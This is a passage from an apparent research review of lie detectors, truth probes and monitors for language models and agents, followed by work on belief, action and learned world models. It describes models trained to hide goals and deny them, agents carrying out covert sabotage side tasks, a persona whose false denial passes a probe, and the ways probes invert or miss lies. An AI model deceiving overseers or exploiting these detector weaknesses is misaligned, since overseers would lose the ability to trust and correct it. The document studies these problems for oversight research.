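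The probe may have learned to associate "I do not know" with honesty, which would be a simpler explanation than Moustafa and colleagues' conclusion that the model represents direct fabrications and false denials of knowledge in opposite ways. Such a probe would do very badly on this dataset, because 125 of the 139 lies for Llama 3.3 70B are denials of knowledge. Al Zami and colleagues point out that checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without looking at any activations, would detect the lies with an AUROC of 0.916.

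To remove the effect of wording, Al Zami and colleagues compared only replies that read "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. They gave the model 60 questions that it could answer and 60 that nobody could, wrote the same denials after each, and subtracted one group's average activations from the other's. This direction separated the lies from the identically worded honest ones on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third. It may partly reflect the subject of the questions, because a text classifier could sort them into the two groups 95% of the time. None of the six detectors the researchers tried caught half the lies on any model when false alarms were limited to 1% of each dataset's honest answers.

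### Role-play and obedience

A model playing a character may say things it would deny as an ordinary assistant. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models yes-or-no questions about basic facts. They collected 8,916 answers, with each model answering once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as the default assistant. They argue that users receive the same false information whether the model is lying or acting, though acting isn't normally considered lying.

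In these data, every false answer followed a character prompt and every true answer followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could score well just by telling the prompts apart. The researchers therefore inserted both the true and the false answers after the same character prompt. They also checked whether the probes were detecting obedience to the prompt rather than truth. For this they used a prompt that posed an arithmetic problem and required the answer in square brackets. They put the correct answer in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so that only the wrong answer followed the instruction.

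The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. Values below 0.5 mean the probe tended to rate true answers as more dishonest than false ones.

| What the probe's training examples contrast | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Only the wrong answer obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
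| Role-play with a reason to lie or not | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Honest and lying answers, read at a "Did you lie?" question | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The researchers' new mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Only one earlier probe passed the obedience test, and it gave inverted results on two of the other tests. The new probe's training data include questions on which the system prompt orders the model to answer wrongly, so the true answer differs from the obedient one. Its perfect score on the obedience test is therefore unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues accept. The 0.976 score is better evidence, because the training data contained none of the characters. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but scored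 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used truth probes to test whether a model comes to believe what its character says. They scored false statements that a historical figure would have accepted, such as Darwin's belief in an ether that carries light. On their scale, 0 is the model's average score for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. Training Llama 3.3 70B to talk like the figure raised the scores of these statements by only 0.05.

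Sturgeon and colleagues compared models trained to talk like a historical figure with a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Emergent misalignment raised the truth probe's scores for false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28. When challenged, the misaligned model stood by its false statements 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the historical-figure models. The researchers caution that a truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. A change in both the probe's scores and the model's behaviour is better evidence of a changed belief than a change in either alone.

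### How a truth probe can invert

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe can get the truth backwards almost every time while the truth remains easy to decode. The experiment is a game in which a system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival, asks for the bit, and supplies a code, such as L for 0 and K for 1. A model that plays well tells an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The letters change on every trial, so no letter always stands for the truth.

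Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on trials with allies, because the model ought to be honest in those. On each of these trials, the secret bit is the same as the answer the game calls for. A probe for the bit and a probe for the required answer therefore have identical labels, and fitting either one gives the same w and b. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. The same weakness appears in the SmartVault example, where the human simulator gives the same answers as the direct translator on every training case.

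In trials with rivals, the required answer is the opposite of the bit. Let a be the probe's AUROC for the bit on these trials, the probability that a random trial with bit 1 scores higher than a random trial with bit 0. The labels are reversed for the required answer, so the AUROC is 1 − a. A probe that scores 0.006 as a detector of the truth therefore scores 0.994 as a detector of the required answer, and its training doesn't determine which of the two it detects.

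Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for telling allies the truth and deceiving rivals, until it lied to rivals on every trial. Probes trained on ally trials, using the final layer just before the answer, averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials over three training runs. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The low score therefore does not by itself show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

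The mixed probes had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal numbers, so separating the labels may not explain all of the improvement. The remedy also requires labelled examples of deception, which an overseer may not have for a system that nobody has caught deceiving. Inversion did not happen in two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. Probes trained on their ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 on their rival trials.

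A probe can classify every honest case correctly and still miss most deceptive ones. Jayabahu wrote several versions of an instruction to deceive rivals and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B. Two probes, one trained on the version being tested and one trained on another version, both classified every ally trial correctly. On the same rival trials, they scored 0.080 and 0.986 respectively.

Jayabahu claims only that a linear probe can decode the bit. Calling the bit a belief would take more evidence, because the system prompt states it and the probe may be recovering a stored copy. In another version of the game, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In Gemma 2 9B, probes could decode a stated bit by layer 4, but they could not decode the inferred bit through layer 16 and decoded it perfectly in later layers. The delay suggests that the model computes the bit instead of copying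 it. However, none of the models lied reliably in this version, so it does not reproduce the main result.

A probe may decode a bit that the model doesn't use. If the model does use it, changing the decoded quantity should change the answer. Jayabahu added the mixed probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model at various strengths. Although this direction revealed the truth perfectly, adding it made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

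### Lies that come from training

In most of these tests, a prompt told the model to lie or to play a part. Overseers have more reason to worry about a model that learned a hidden goal during training and lies to conceal it. Researchers study this case with *model organisms*, models they deliberately train to have a hidden fault.

A model organism is a fair test of a lie detector only if it believes the opposite of what it says. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might just have learned to repeat the claim. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. They then trained 13 new ones on two Qwen models and kept only the lies for which the belief appeared in the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. One of these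 models reasoned that the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. It also used feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing gives 0.5. The Apollo probe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the model organisms, and the "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought did best, with 0.82, but the researchers had selected cases in which the chain of thought revealed the lie. This problem is hard to avoid because proving that a model holds a belief is itself a form of lie detection. Every such test therefore leaves out the lies that nobody can yet verify.

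Cooney and colleagues think a detector might still contribute some evidence to a wider audit, but is far from supporting a claim such as "this model does not believe it has this goal, with 95% confidence".

Hollinsworth and colleagues later got much better results on seven of the same model organisms and one of their own. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations of 28 types. In many of these conversations, the user asks afterwards whether the model answered accurately. Answering "yes" is honest in some and a lie in others, so a probe can't identify lies from the word alone. Their most flexible probe combines activations from many tokens and six layers. On their test with denials of a hidden goal, this probe had an AUROC above 0.90 for five of the eight model organisms.

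A much simpler method did about as well on this test. The researchers asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe, so the probe added little to what could be learned from the model's output probabilities.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on coding agents instructed to carry out a hidden side task. After each action, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the two possible answers. On the benchmark SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best language model that monitored only the actions. At a 1% false alarm rate, one probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on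 Kimi K3.

The comparison favours the probes in one respect, because the agent's activations reflect the instructions in its system prompt, which the monitors never saw. But detecting those instructions would not have been enough, since the probes also had to distinguish the harmless steps before the sabotage from those after it began. The researchers set every detector's threshold on the test data, which nobody can do for an agent already in use.

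Hollinsworth and colleagues built a model organism that steered people toward a fictional cloud provider only if the system prompt identified them as business customers. When it denied this goal to business customers, the probe detected the lie with an AUROC of 0.997. The probe flagged only 2% of the same denials to users of the free version. The researchers suggest that the persona for free users may, in a sense, believe that it has no such goal. An auditor who questioned only that persona would get a denial that passed the lie detector, even though the model steers business customers.

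### Truth, belief and intent

A detector might track whether a statement is true, whether the model believes it, or whether the model means to mislead someone. Training labels can identify one of these only if the examples include cases where it differs from the other two.

The labels "true" and "false" record whether a statement is true, not whether the model believes it. If the examples are statements about simple facts that the model knows, truth and belief always agree, so the labels can't separate them. Many tests have the same limitation. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the default assistant got wrong, and Cooney and colleagues did the same for their prompted lies. A probe that succeeds on such data may track either truth or belief, and an overseer needs to know which in order to tell a lie from an honest mistake.

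Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on exam questions that a model answered the same way in ten out of ten attempts. They treated that answer as the model's belief, whether or not it was correct, then gave the model a hint that led it to change its answer. On all but the smallest models, their most flexible probe detected the changed answers well.

No one has comparable labels for intent. The closest substitute is to label examples by whether the prompt told the model to be honest or dishonest. Natarajan and colleagues interpret probes trained on these labels as detectors of deceptive intent, but Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a model told to play a liar intends to deceive anyone. Probes still distinguished the two instructions when Jayabahu inserted replies that gave no value for the secret bit and so could not be lies about it. The standard probe that Natarajan and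 colleagues tested also flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, a role that gave it a reason to lie.

Even a perfect lie detector would reveal little about what an agent will do next. It compares a statement with a belief, so it can't be used when the agent acts without saying anything, and it should not flag an agent that honestly announces a harmful plan. A system that sincerely considers its harmful behaviour right also has no lie to detect. Probes for intent may not fill this gap. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports that one such probe clearly distinguished only one of two harmful models built on Mistral 7B from the ordinary model.

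Jayabahu's game shows that knowing a model's belief can reveal little about how it will act. Suppose half the users are rivals and an overseer can read the secret bit perfectly. The model will tell an ally the bit and a rival the opposite, so from the bit alone the overseer could predict its answer no better than chance. The overseer would also have to know whether the model thinks the user is an ally or a rival, and what it tells each.

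## Does a belief that can be decoded govern what the agent does?

A probe's accuracy does not show that the agent uses the fact the probe decodes. If a robot's motor commands depend only on its distance from a gate, an overseer who correctly decodes from the robot's activations that the gate is locked learns nothing about whether the robot will push it.

### Four criteria for a belief

Some philosophers reserve the word "belief" for information that also guides behaviour. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) proposed four criteria, each a matter of degree, for calling something inside a language model a belief. They argue that accuracy or coherence alone would count too many things as beliefs.

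*Accuracy* means that what the probe decodes is mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. It is required because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. But on any set of settled facts, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by most Westerners, and an accurate probe may have found one of those instead.

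*Coherence* means that the decoded beliefs fit together. If the probe finds that the model believes a sentence, it should also find that the model disbelieves the sentence's negation and believes its paraphrases. Researchers can test this without knowing whether the sentence is true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer can't be confident both that it is even and that it is odd. A probe can easily pass this test by accident, though, because the facts of a consistent fictional world are coherent too.

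*Uniformity* means that the same decoding method works across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this as a practical requirement. A model might track truth differently for cities than for numbers, and an overseer could then read its beliefs only on subjects where someone had already trained a probe.

*Use* means that the model relies on the representation to produce its output, as an agent relies on a belief. This is hard to test. If researchers edit a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, they can check whether the model now continues with "is" instead of "are". But they can't predict the effect of editing a belief unless they also know the model's goals, because a truthful model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs but will say opposite things.

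In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against all four criteria. They trained linear probes on the activations that pass from layer to layer and on single attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed behaviour, which is evidence of use. Coherence was moderate. Probes trained on varied data yielded truth directions that were consistent across subjects, as uniformity requires. Results were especially encouraging for single heads.

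That is good evidence that some decodable truth directions can influence a model. An overseer also needs to know whether an agent's ordinary actions depend on what it believes about its surroundings. A direction may change behaviour when someone strongly intervenes on it and still play little part in the agent's own decisions.

### The belief-action gap in a grid world

Okcu and colleagues tried to measure how well an agent's actions fit its beliefs. Their agent, OpenAI's open language model gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal in a 9 by 9 grid drawn in text. At each step, the prompt showed the whole grid and whether the agent held the key, but no history. The model wrote out its reasoning and chose left, right, up or down. A move into a wall or the locked door left it where it was, and every other move worked. The researchers collected 200 runs with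 3,194 decisions. For comparison, they also had the model choose at each step without reasoning.

The researchers estimated the agent's belief with probes for its position, the key and the door, read from the last three tokens of either the prompt or the reasoning. Together the probes give a probability q(s) for each of the 142 possible states s.

To estimate what the agent wanted, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backward from choices to preferences. It gives each state a value g(s), computed from the model's activations in that state, and assumes that the agent tends to choose moves that lead to valuable states:

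P(a | s) ∝ exp(g(T(s, a)))

Here T(s, a) is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. Fitting adjusts g until the actions the agent took are as probable as possible. The expected value of an action under the agent's belief is then

V(a) = Σₛ q(s) g(T(s, a))

If the agent takes action a, the researchers define two quantities:

- R = max V(a′) − V(a), the *belief-action gap*
- I = Σₛ q(s) max g(T(s, a′)) − max V(a′), the *value of perfect information*

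Each maximum is over all the actions a′ the agent could take. R is the value the agent loses by not taking the best action given its belief. I is the value it could gain by learning the true state before choosing. Their sum is the agent's expected regret, which compares its action with the best action in each possible state.

In an example that Okcu and colleagues constructed, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47 under its belief, although moving up has an expected value of 3.95. If it could learn its location before choosing, it could expect 5.34. So R is 3.95 − 2.47 = 1.48 and I is 5.34 − 3.95 = 1.39. The expected regret is their sum, 2.87, and a better sensor could remove only the 1.39.

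The table gives the averages before and after reasoning. Entropy measures how spread out the decoded belief is.

| Decisions | Reasoning | R | I | Expected regret (R + I) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Before | 0.467 | 0.214 | 0.681 | 1.494 |
| All | After | 0.268 | 0.314 | 0.582 | 2.085 |
| Those where every probe was right | Before | 0.514 | 0.163 | 0.676 | 1.106 |
| Those where every probe was right | After | 0.288 | 0.266 | 0.554 | 1.811 |
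| Those in states absent from the probes' training | Before | 0.316 | 0.384 | 0.700 | 2.788 |
| Those in states absent from the probes' training | After | 0.199 | 0.472 | 0.670 | 3.020 |

After reasoning, the agent's actions matched its decoded belief more closely, even though that belief had become less precise. Reasoning therefore doesn't seem to have helped by giving the agent a more precise belief about where it was.

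The rise in entropy may reflect the probes more than the agent. The grid stays in the prompt, so the model can look up its position at any time and doesn't have to store it in the last tokens of its reasoning. On new states, the position probe found the right cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after, compared with about 2.6% for guessing.

The estimated values are also weak predictors of the agent's actions. In new states, they predicted 29.2% of actions before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. The researchers fitted the values separately in the two conditions, each time making the agent's actions look as valuable as possible. Some of the fall in R could therefore come from the better fit after reasoning.

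As a control, Okcu and colleagues fitted the values to a perfect planner's moves instead of the agent's. In a separate grid with four rooms, this raised prediction accuracy from 45.4% to 96.0% using the same activations, so the activations held enough information to support good choices. But the fitted model had also learned from the planner's moves which choices were good, so the control doesn't show that the agent itself encoded this.

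### What changes the agent's mind

To find out when the agent decided, the researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose. In half of the 1,276 decisions they studied this way, its preferred action had stopped changing by about the midpoint of the reasoning. When the agent stated its choice in the text, its preference had nearly always settled first, typically about 500 tokens earlier.

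The model's beliefs rarely changed when its preferred action did. The researchers asked it separately about the four neighbouring cells, the key and the door. At 682 points where its preferred action changed, the correctness of any of these six answers changed only 14 times. The preference switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases all six answers stayed correct. The model may have changed its beliefs about something the researchers didn't ask about, such as the route beyond the next cell or the effect of a move.

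The written reasoning had much more influence. In 396 cases, Okcu and colleagues followed the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another. The model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action it had originally chosen after that reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the action it had originally chosen for that grid. Telling the model to ignore the mismatched reasoning made little difference. The transplanted text contained a description of the other situation and arguments about what to do, so the experiment doesn't show which of them redirected the agent.

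Adding a single sentence could also change the agent's choice. The researchers added a claim that the agent's second choice was the correct move. The agent switched to that move every time if it had given its original action a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases.

Editing the activations had far less effect. The researchers chose a stretch of up to 12 reasoning tokens from which they could decode how settled the model's decision was. Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action 3.6% of the time, no more often than adding a random direction did. Replacing all the activations in the stretch with those from another decision produced the intended action 20.8% of the time.

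These edits targeted the choice of action, and the probe at that site measured decisiveness. They did not change the agent's beliefs about its position, the key or the door, so their failure is not direct evidence that the agent ignores such beliefs. The edits also left the earlier reasoning in place, so the model still had access to its arguments for the original choice.

### Ignored beliefs or mispredicted moves?

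The formulas for R and I contain the transition function T, and Okcu and colleagues used the true one. But an agent chooses its moves based on what it expects them to do. If its transition model is wrong, it may appear to ignore its beliefs even when it is acting on them consistently.

Suppose an agent knows exactly where it is and wants to reach the cell above, which has a value of 3, rather than the cell below, which has a value of 1. Its transition model has the two directions reversed, so it moves down. This is the best move under its own transition model, so its belief-action gap is zero. Under the true transition function, R is 3 − 1 = 2. An overseer relying on this value of R might try to strengthen the link between the agent's beliefs and its decisions, even though the fault is in its predictions.

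The same error could also look like a strange preference. Inverse reinforcement learning also uses the true T, so if the agent reverses the directions often enough, the result may be an inferred preference for the lower cells. R would then be small, and the agent would appear to be pursuing an odd goal efficiently.

In three of its failures, the agent chose to move into a wall even though, when the researchers asked, it correctly reported that the direction was blocked. Anyone who knows that a cell is blocked would normally expect a move into it to fail, so it seems more likely that the agent had the relevant fact and did not use it than that its transition model was mistaken.

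But three cases can't explain an average over 3,194 decisions. The reports also came from separate runs of the model, and those runs may have computed something that played no part in the original choice. And "that cell is a wall" is a belief about the present, so an agent could hold it and still predict that the move will succeed, though this is unlikely.

The researchers' list of 38 questions includes some about whether each move would hit a wall and where it would take the agent. Those would help, but the published accuracy figures cover only questions about the present. Replacing T with the model's predicted destinations, both in fitting the values and in calculating R, would show how much of the gap comes from mispredicted moves. It would be even better to decode the predictions from the original decision's activations, and other researchers have already decoded multi-step plans in the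 same grid world.

### Beliefs in strategic games

Games with stated payoffs avoid some of these difficulties, because the prompt gives the agent its goal and the result of every combination of moves. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b in three kinds of game. In the simplest, the model repeatedly chose between actions A and B against an opponent whose choices followed fixed probabilities. The other two were The Chameleon, a party game in which one player has to hide that they don't know a secret word, and a small version of poker.

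The researchers trained linear probes to recover hidden facts, such as the opponent's strategy or card, just before the model acted. They also asked the model for the same facts. The probes were more accurate than the model's reports in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder readout instead of a trained probe.

They then calculated how well the model could have played by acting on the decoded belief. Suppose A earns 6 points if the opponent also plays A and 1 point if it plays B, while B always earns 3. If p is the probability that the opponent plays A, then A earns 6p + 1 × (1 − p) on average, which is more than 3 whenever p is above 0.4, so the model needs only a rough estimate of p to choose well.

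Choosing the best action under the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of the simple games. For Llama, it would have captured 96.2% of the possible improvement over what the model earned. Llama's actual play got only 34.4% of the way from random choice to perfect play. The result held when the researchers looked only at the model's most probable action, so it was not caused by the model's occasional random choices.

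This shows that the models failed to use information within their reach, but it is weaker evidence about beliefs. The opponent's strategy is close to a count of its past moves, which the prompt lists. Sobotka and colleagues found that a linear predictor trained directly on the game's history predicted the strategy nearly as well as the probe did. So the probe may have recovered a record of past moves that the model had never turned into an expectation about the next one. The models' reported beliefs are stronger evidence, because the models stated those estimates themselves and acting on them would also have improved their play.

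Some of the failure came from a preference for the letter A. When A was the better action, the models often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was better, their probabilities for B were lower and varied widely. The preference persisted when the researchers changed the order of the options. An overseer could therefore know the model's belief, its goal and the payoffs, and still predict its action wrongly.

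Sobotka and colleagues also pushed the models' activations toward a different belief about the opponent. In about 70% of trials in the simple games, against 50% expected by chance, this moved the models' play toward what it would have been if the belief were true. For gpt-oss-20b in poker, the result was no better than chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' play much more, but did not consistently earn them more points.

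Steering may also be weak because the probe's direction is only one part of what the model uses to choose. The researchers reply that this would still be a failure to use good information. Whatever a linear probe can decode is also available to every later component of the network, and the model then only has to compare two expected payoffs. That is a fair answer to why the model plays badly, but an overseer still needs to know whether the model fails to use its belief or the probe has found something other than the belief the model acts on, because the two problems need different remedies.

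In one experiment, the opponent could be one of two types that differed only in their payoffs, and the probes could barely identify which. Yet the larger models chose the best action more often than in easier versions where the probes identified the type better. They may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without working out its type. An overseer who found no belief about the opponent would have been wrong to conclude that the model could not exploit the opponent.

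The gap may also depend on how capable the model is. When Sobotka and colleagues tested the beliefs that GPT-5.4 mini reported, the gap largely closed in games with two actions but reappeared with three.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

Researchers can also study what governs a choice without examining the model's internals. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, gave language models pairs of options and asked which was better and which attribute had mattered most. In one set, the options were drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The prompt contained all the relevant facts, so the experiment examined how the models weighed them.

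From each model's choices, the researchers estimated a weight β for every attribute. An attribute's contribution is β × d, where d is the number of levels by which the first option beats the second. If safety has a weight of 0.8 and the first drug is two levels safer, safety contributes 1.6 in favour of the first drug. If efficacy has a weight of 1.2 and the second drug is one level more effective, efficacy contributes 1.2 against the first drug. The model should then tend to choose the first drug, mainly because it is safer.

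These weights predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on new pairs, but the attribute a model named matched the main driver only 61.0% of the time. In some of the mismatches, two attributes had nearly equal influence. To test the rest, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute from the description in 314 cases of disagreement. Removing the estimated driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0%.

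Freedman and Toni call these stable tendencies "superficial beliefs", after a philosophical view that to have a belief is to behave in certain regular ways. In this report's terms, the weights are closer to preferences than to beliefs about the state of the world. The experiment still gives a useful way to test whether a claimed factor drives a decision. If it does, removing it should change the decision more often than removing something else. The test applies whether the claim comes from a probe or from the model's explanation.

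### Evidence that beliefs do drive answers

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion. They asked Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions with two competing answers. A prompt might say that the capital of France is New York and then ask what the capital is. The model reasoned freely and then gave a final answer, which the researchers counted as its action.

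The paper defines a belief as a representation of a concept, such as Paris or New York, that emerges in response to the prompt. It measures a belief's strength by copying the activations from one point in the reasoning into a fresh prompt that begins "Sure, I'll tell you about", and checking whether the model starts describing Paris. A belief's *dominance* is the share of points and layers from which this works. Subtracting the other answer's dominance from the original answer's gives a score that is positive when the original is stronger.

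In Gemma, the median score was 0.45 when the prompt contained only the question. It fell to 0.34 when the prompt mentioned the false answer in a neutral sentence, and to −0.35 when the prompt asserted the false answer. The measure therefore reflects more than whether a word appears in the prompt. The scores also matched the models' final answers, since the answer a model chose was usually the dominant one.

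To test for causation, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues found activations that represented the answer the model had not chosen and added them repeatedly during the reasoning, stopping before the final answer. This raised that answer's relative probability in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the direction of the change.

The result supports a causal link, but the step from belief to action is very short. A model that believes Paris is the capital only has to say "Paris", without having to predict the effects of several actions or compare their value. Adding a representation of New York could also make the words "New York" more likely without changing what the model takes the capital to be.

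### What would reconcile the findings

The steering experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since they counted different things as success.

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | What counted as success | Success rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okcu and colleagues | A direction for an action, in up to 12 reasoning tokens | The agent switches to the intended action | 3.6% | 3.6% for a random direction |
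| Sobotka and colleagues, simple games | A direction for a belief about the opponent | Play moves closer to what the belief would produce | About 70% | 50% by chance |
| Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues | A representation of the rival answer, repeatedly during reasoning | The balance between the answers shifts the intended way | 66.7% to 85.4% | 50% by chance |

Sobotka and colleagues call their result a weak causal influence, while Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call a similar rate evidence that beliefs drive action. Both results are compatible with beliefs that usually push behaviour in the right direction but often not far enough to change it. Okcu and colleagues used a harder test, because a small shift in the agent's preferences would not have counted.

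Timing may explain some of the remaining difference. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues intervened throughout the reasoning, so the change could affect the text the model wrote next, and the grid-world experiments show that such text strongly controls the choice. In the simple games, the models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing from the altered belief.

A more decisive experiment would change one belief in one agent and follow the effects. In the grid world, researchers could alter the agent's representation of whether the door is open, both before and after it reasons. They would then ask the agent whether the door is open and what would happen if it moved into the door, and let it choose a move. They would need to record how far the probabilities shifted as well as whether the choice changed, and compare the results with those of a random change to the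 representation of the same size.

If none of the three responses changes, the probe probably did not find the belief the agent uses, or the edit was too weak. If the agent now says that the door is open but still predicts that it will be stopped, the changed belief is not reaching its transition model. If its prediction changes too but it still avoids the door when going through is the best route, the failure is in how it turns predictions into actions.

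## How can the transition model of a model-based agent be inspected and tested?

Engineers can usually query a model-based agent's transition model directly, but its predictions are latent states, and what a latent state contains depends on training. In some agents it holds nearly everything in the camera image, while in others it may hold little more than a forecast of the score. Even if people can read the predictions, they still have to check whether the predictions are right.

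### What training makes a latent state keep

DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed, is trained partly by penalising differences between the real image and the one its decoder rebuilds from the latent state. The latent state therefore has to keep most of what is visible, whether or not it matters for the task. Small objects are a weak point, because an object that covers only a few pixels adds little to the penalty.

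TD-MPC2 has no decoder. It learns to predict its own next latent state, the reward, and the value, which is the total future reward the agent can expect from a state. The latent state can omit a visible detail that affects neither reward nor value without making these predictions worse, and omitting it may even make the next latent state easier to predict.

LeWM learns without any reward. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained an encoder and a predictor together on recorded images and actions, using the loss

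L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

Here ẑₜ₊₁ is the latent state that the predictor expects and zₜ₊₁ is the one the encoder produces from the next image. If the loss had only the first term, the encoder could make every prediction perfect by giving every image the same latent state, a failure called collapse. The second term prevents this by penalising a collection of latent states Z whose distribution is far from a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions). LeWM projects the latent states onto 1,024 random directions and tests whether the values along each one follow a bell curve. The penalty makes the latent states varied but doesn't specify which facts they should represent, so the encoder may favour features that are easy to predict over harder ones.

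MuZero, from DeepMind, has the least demanding objective of the four. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained it to predict the reward, the value and the policy, meaning the moves that its own search would favour. They roll the model forward five steps along a real sequence of actions and add up the errors in these three predictions. The latent state doesn't have to match the true state of the game or contain enough information to reconstruct the board. They write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

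| Design | What training penalises | Decoder | What the latent state can lose cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Errors in the rebuilt image, the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode continues | Yes | Details that cover few pixels |
| TD-MPC2 | Errors in the next latent state, the reward and the value | No | Anything that affects neither reward nor value |
| LeWM | Errors in the next latent state, and latent states that are too alike | No | Features that are hard to predict |
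| MuZero | Errors in the reward, the value and the policy | No | Anything that affects none of the three |

The designs also use their transition models at different times. TD-MPC2, LeWM and MuZero use the model to search through possible actions before they act. DreamerV3 uses its model during training to generate imagined rollouts, on which it trains a policy that afterwards acts directly. Inspecting DreamerV3's transition model therefore shows what shaped the policy, but not how the policy chooses its next action.

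### When a model only has to predict value

Suppose a robot gets one point for passing through a gate and loses nothing for damaging it. When it pushes, the gate opens with probability 0.6, breaks with probability 0.3 and stays shut with probability 0.1. The robot can pass through an open or broken gate, so both are worth 1 and pushing has an expected value of 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. A transition model that assigns probability 0.9 to the gate opening and 0 to it breaking gives the same value, so training on value can't distinguish it from the true model. Its latent state may represent broken and open gates identically, in which case no probe or decoder can recover the difference.

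The general idea is *value equivalence*, which Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2020. A learned model T̂ is value-equivalent to the true T if it predicts the same rewards and if

Σₛ′ T̂(s′ | s, a) v(s′) = Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

for a chosen set of value functions v and for the actions that a chosen set of policies would take. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, fewer models qualify as these sets grow, until only the true model remains. If the set included a value function that scored a broken gate at −5, the true expected value of pushing would be 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9, while the faulty model would still give 0.9. A reward that penalises damage therefore forces the model to represent damage. This is awkward for oversight, because the harms an overseer most needs to foresee include those that the designers forgot to put in the reward.

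MuZero's training pushes its model towards value equivalence, as *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) showed mathematically, but in practice the model may fall short even of that. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 agents each on the control tasks Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward each learned model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence actually earned. Predictions one or two steps ahead were very accurate, but the errors grew with the number of steps, even along the agent's usual course of action. They were also larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose.

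When He and colleagues let the search explore without guidance from the policy network, it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With that guidance, the search mostly stays among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. An overseer who uses such a model to predict the results of an action the agent would never normally take is therefore using it where it is least accurate. The problem is less severe in Go, where Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played as well as a program with the true rules, even when it searched for ten seconds per move instead of the tenth of a second used in training.

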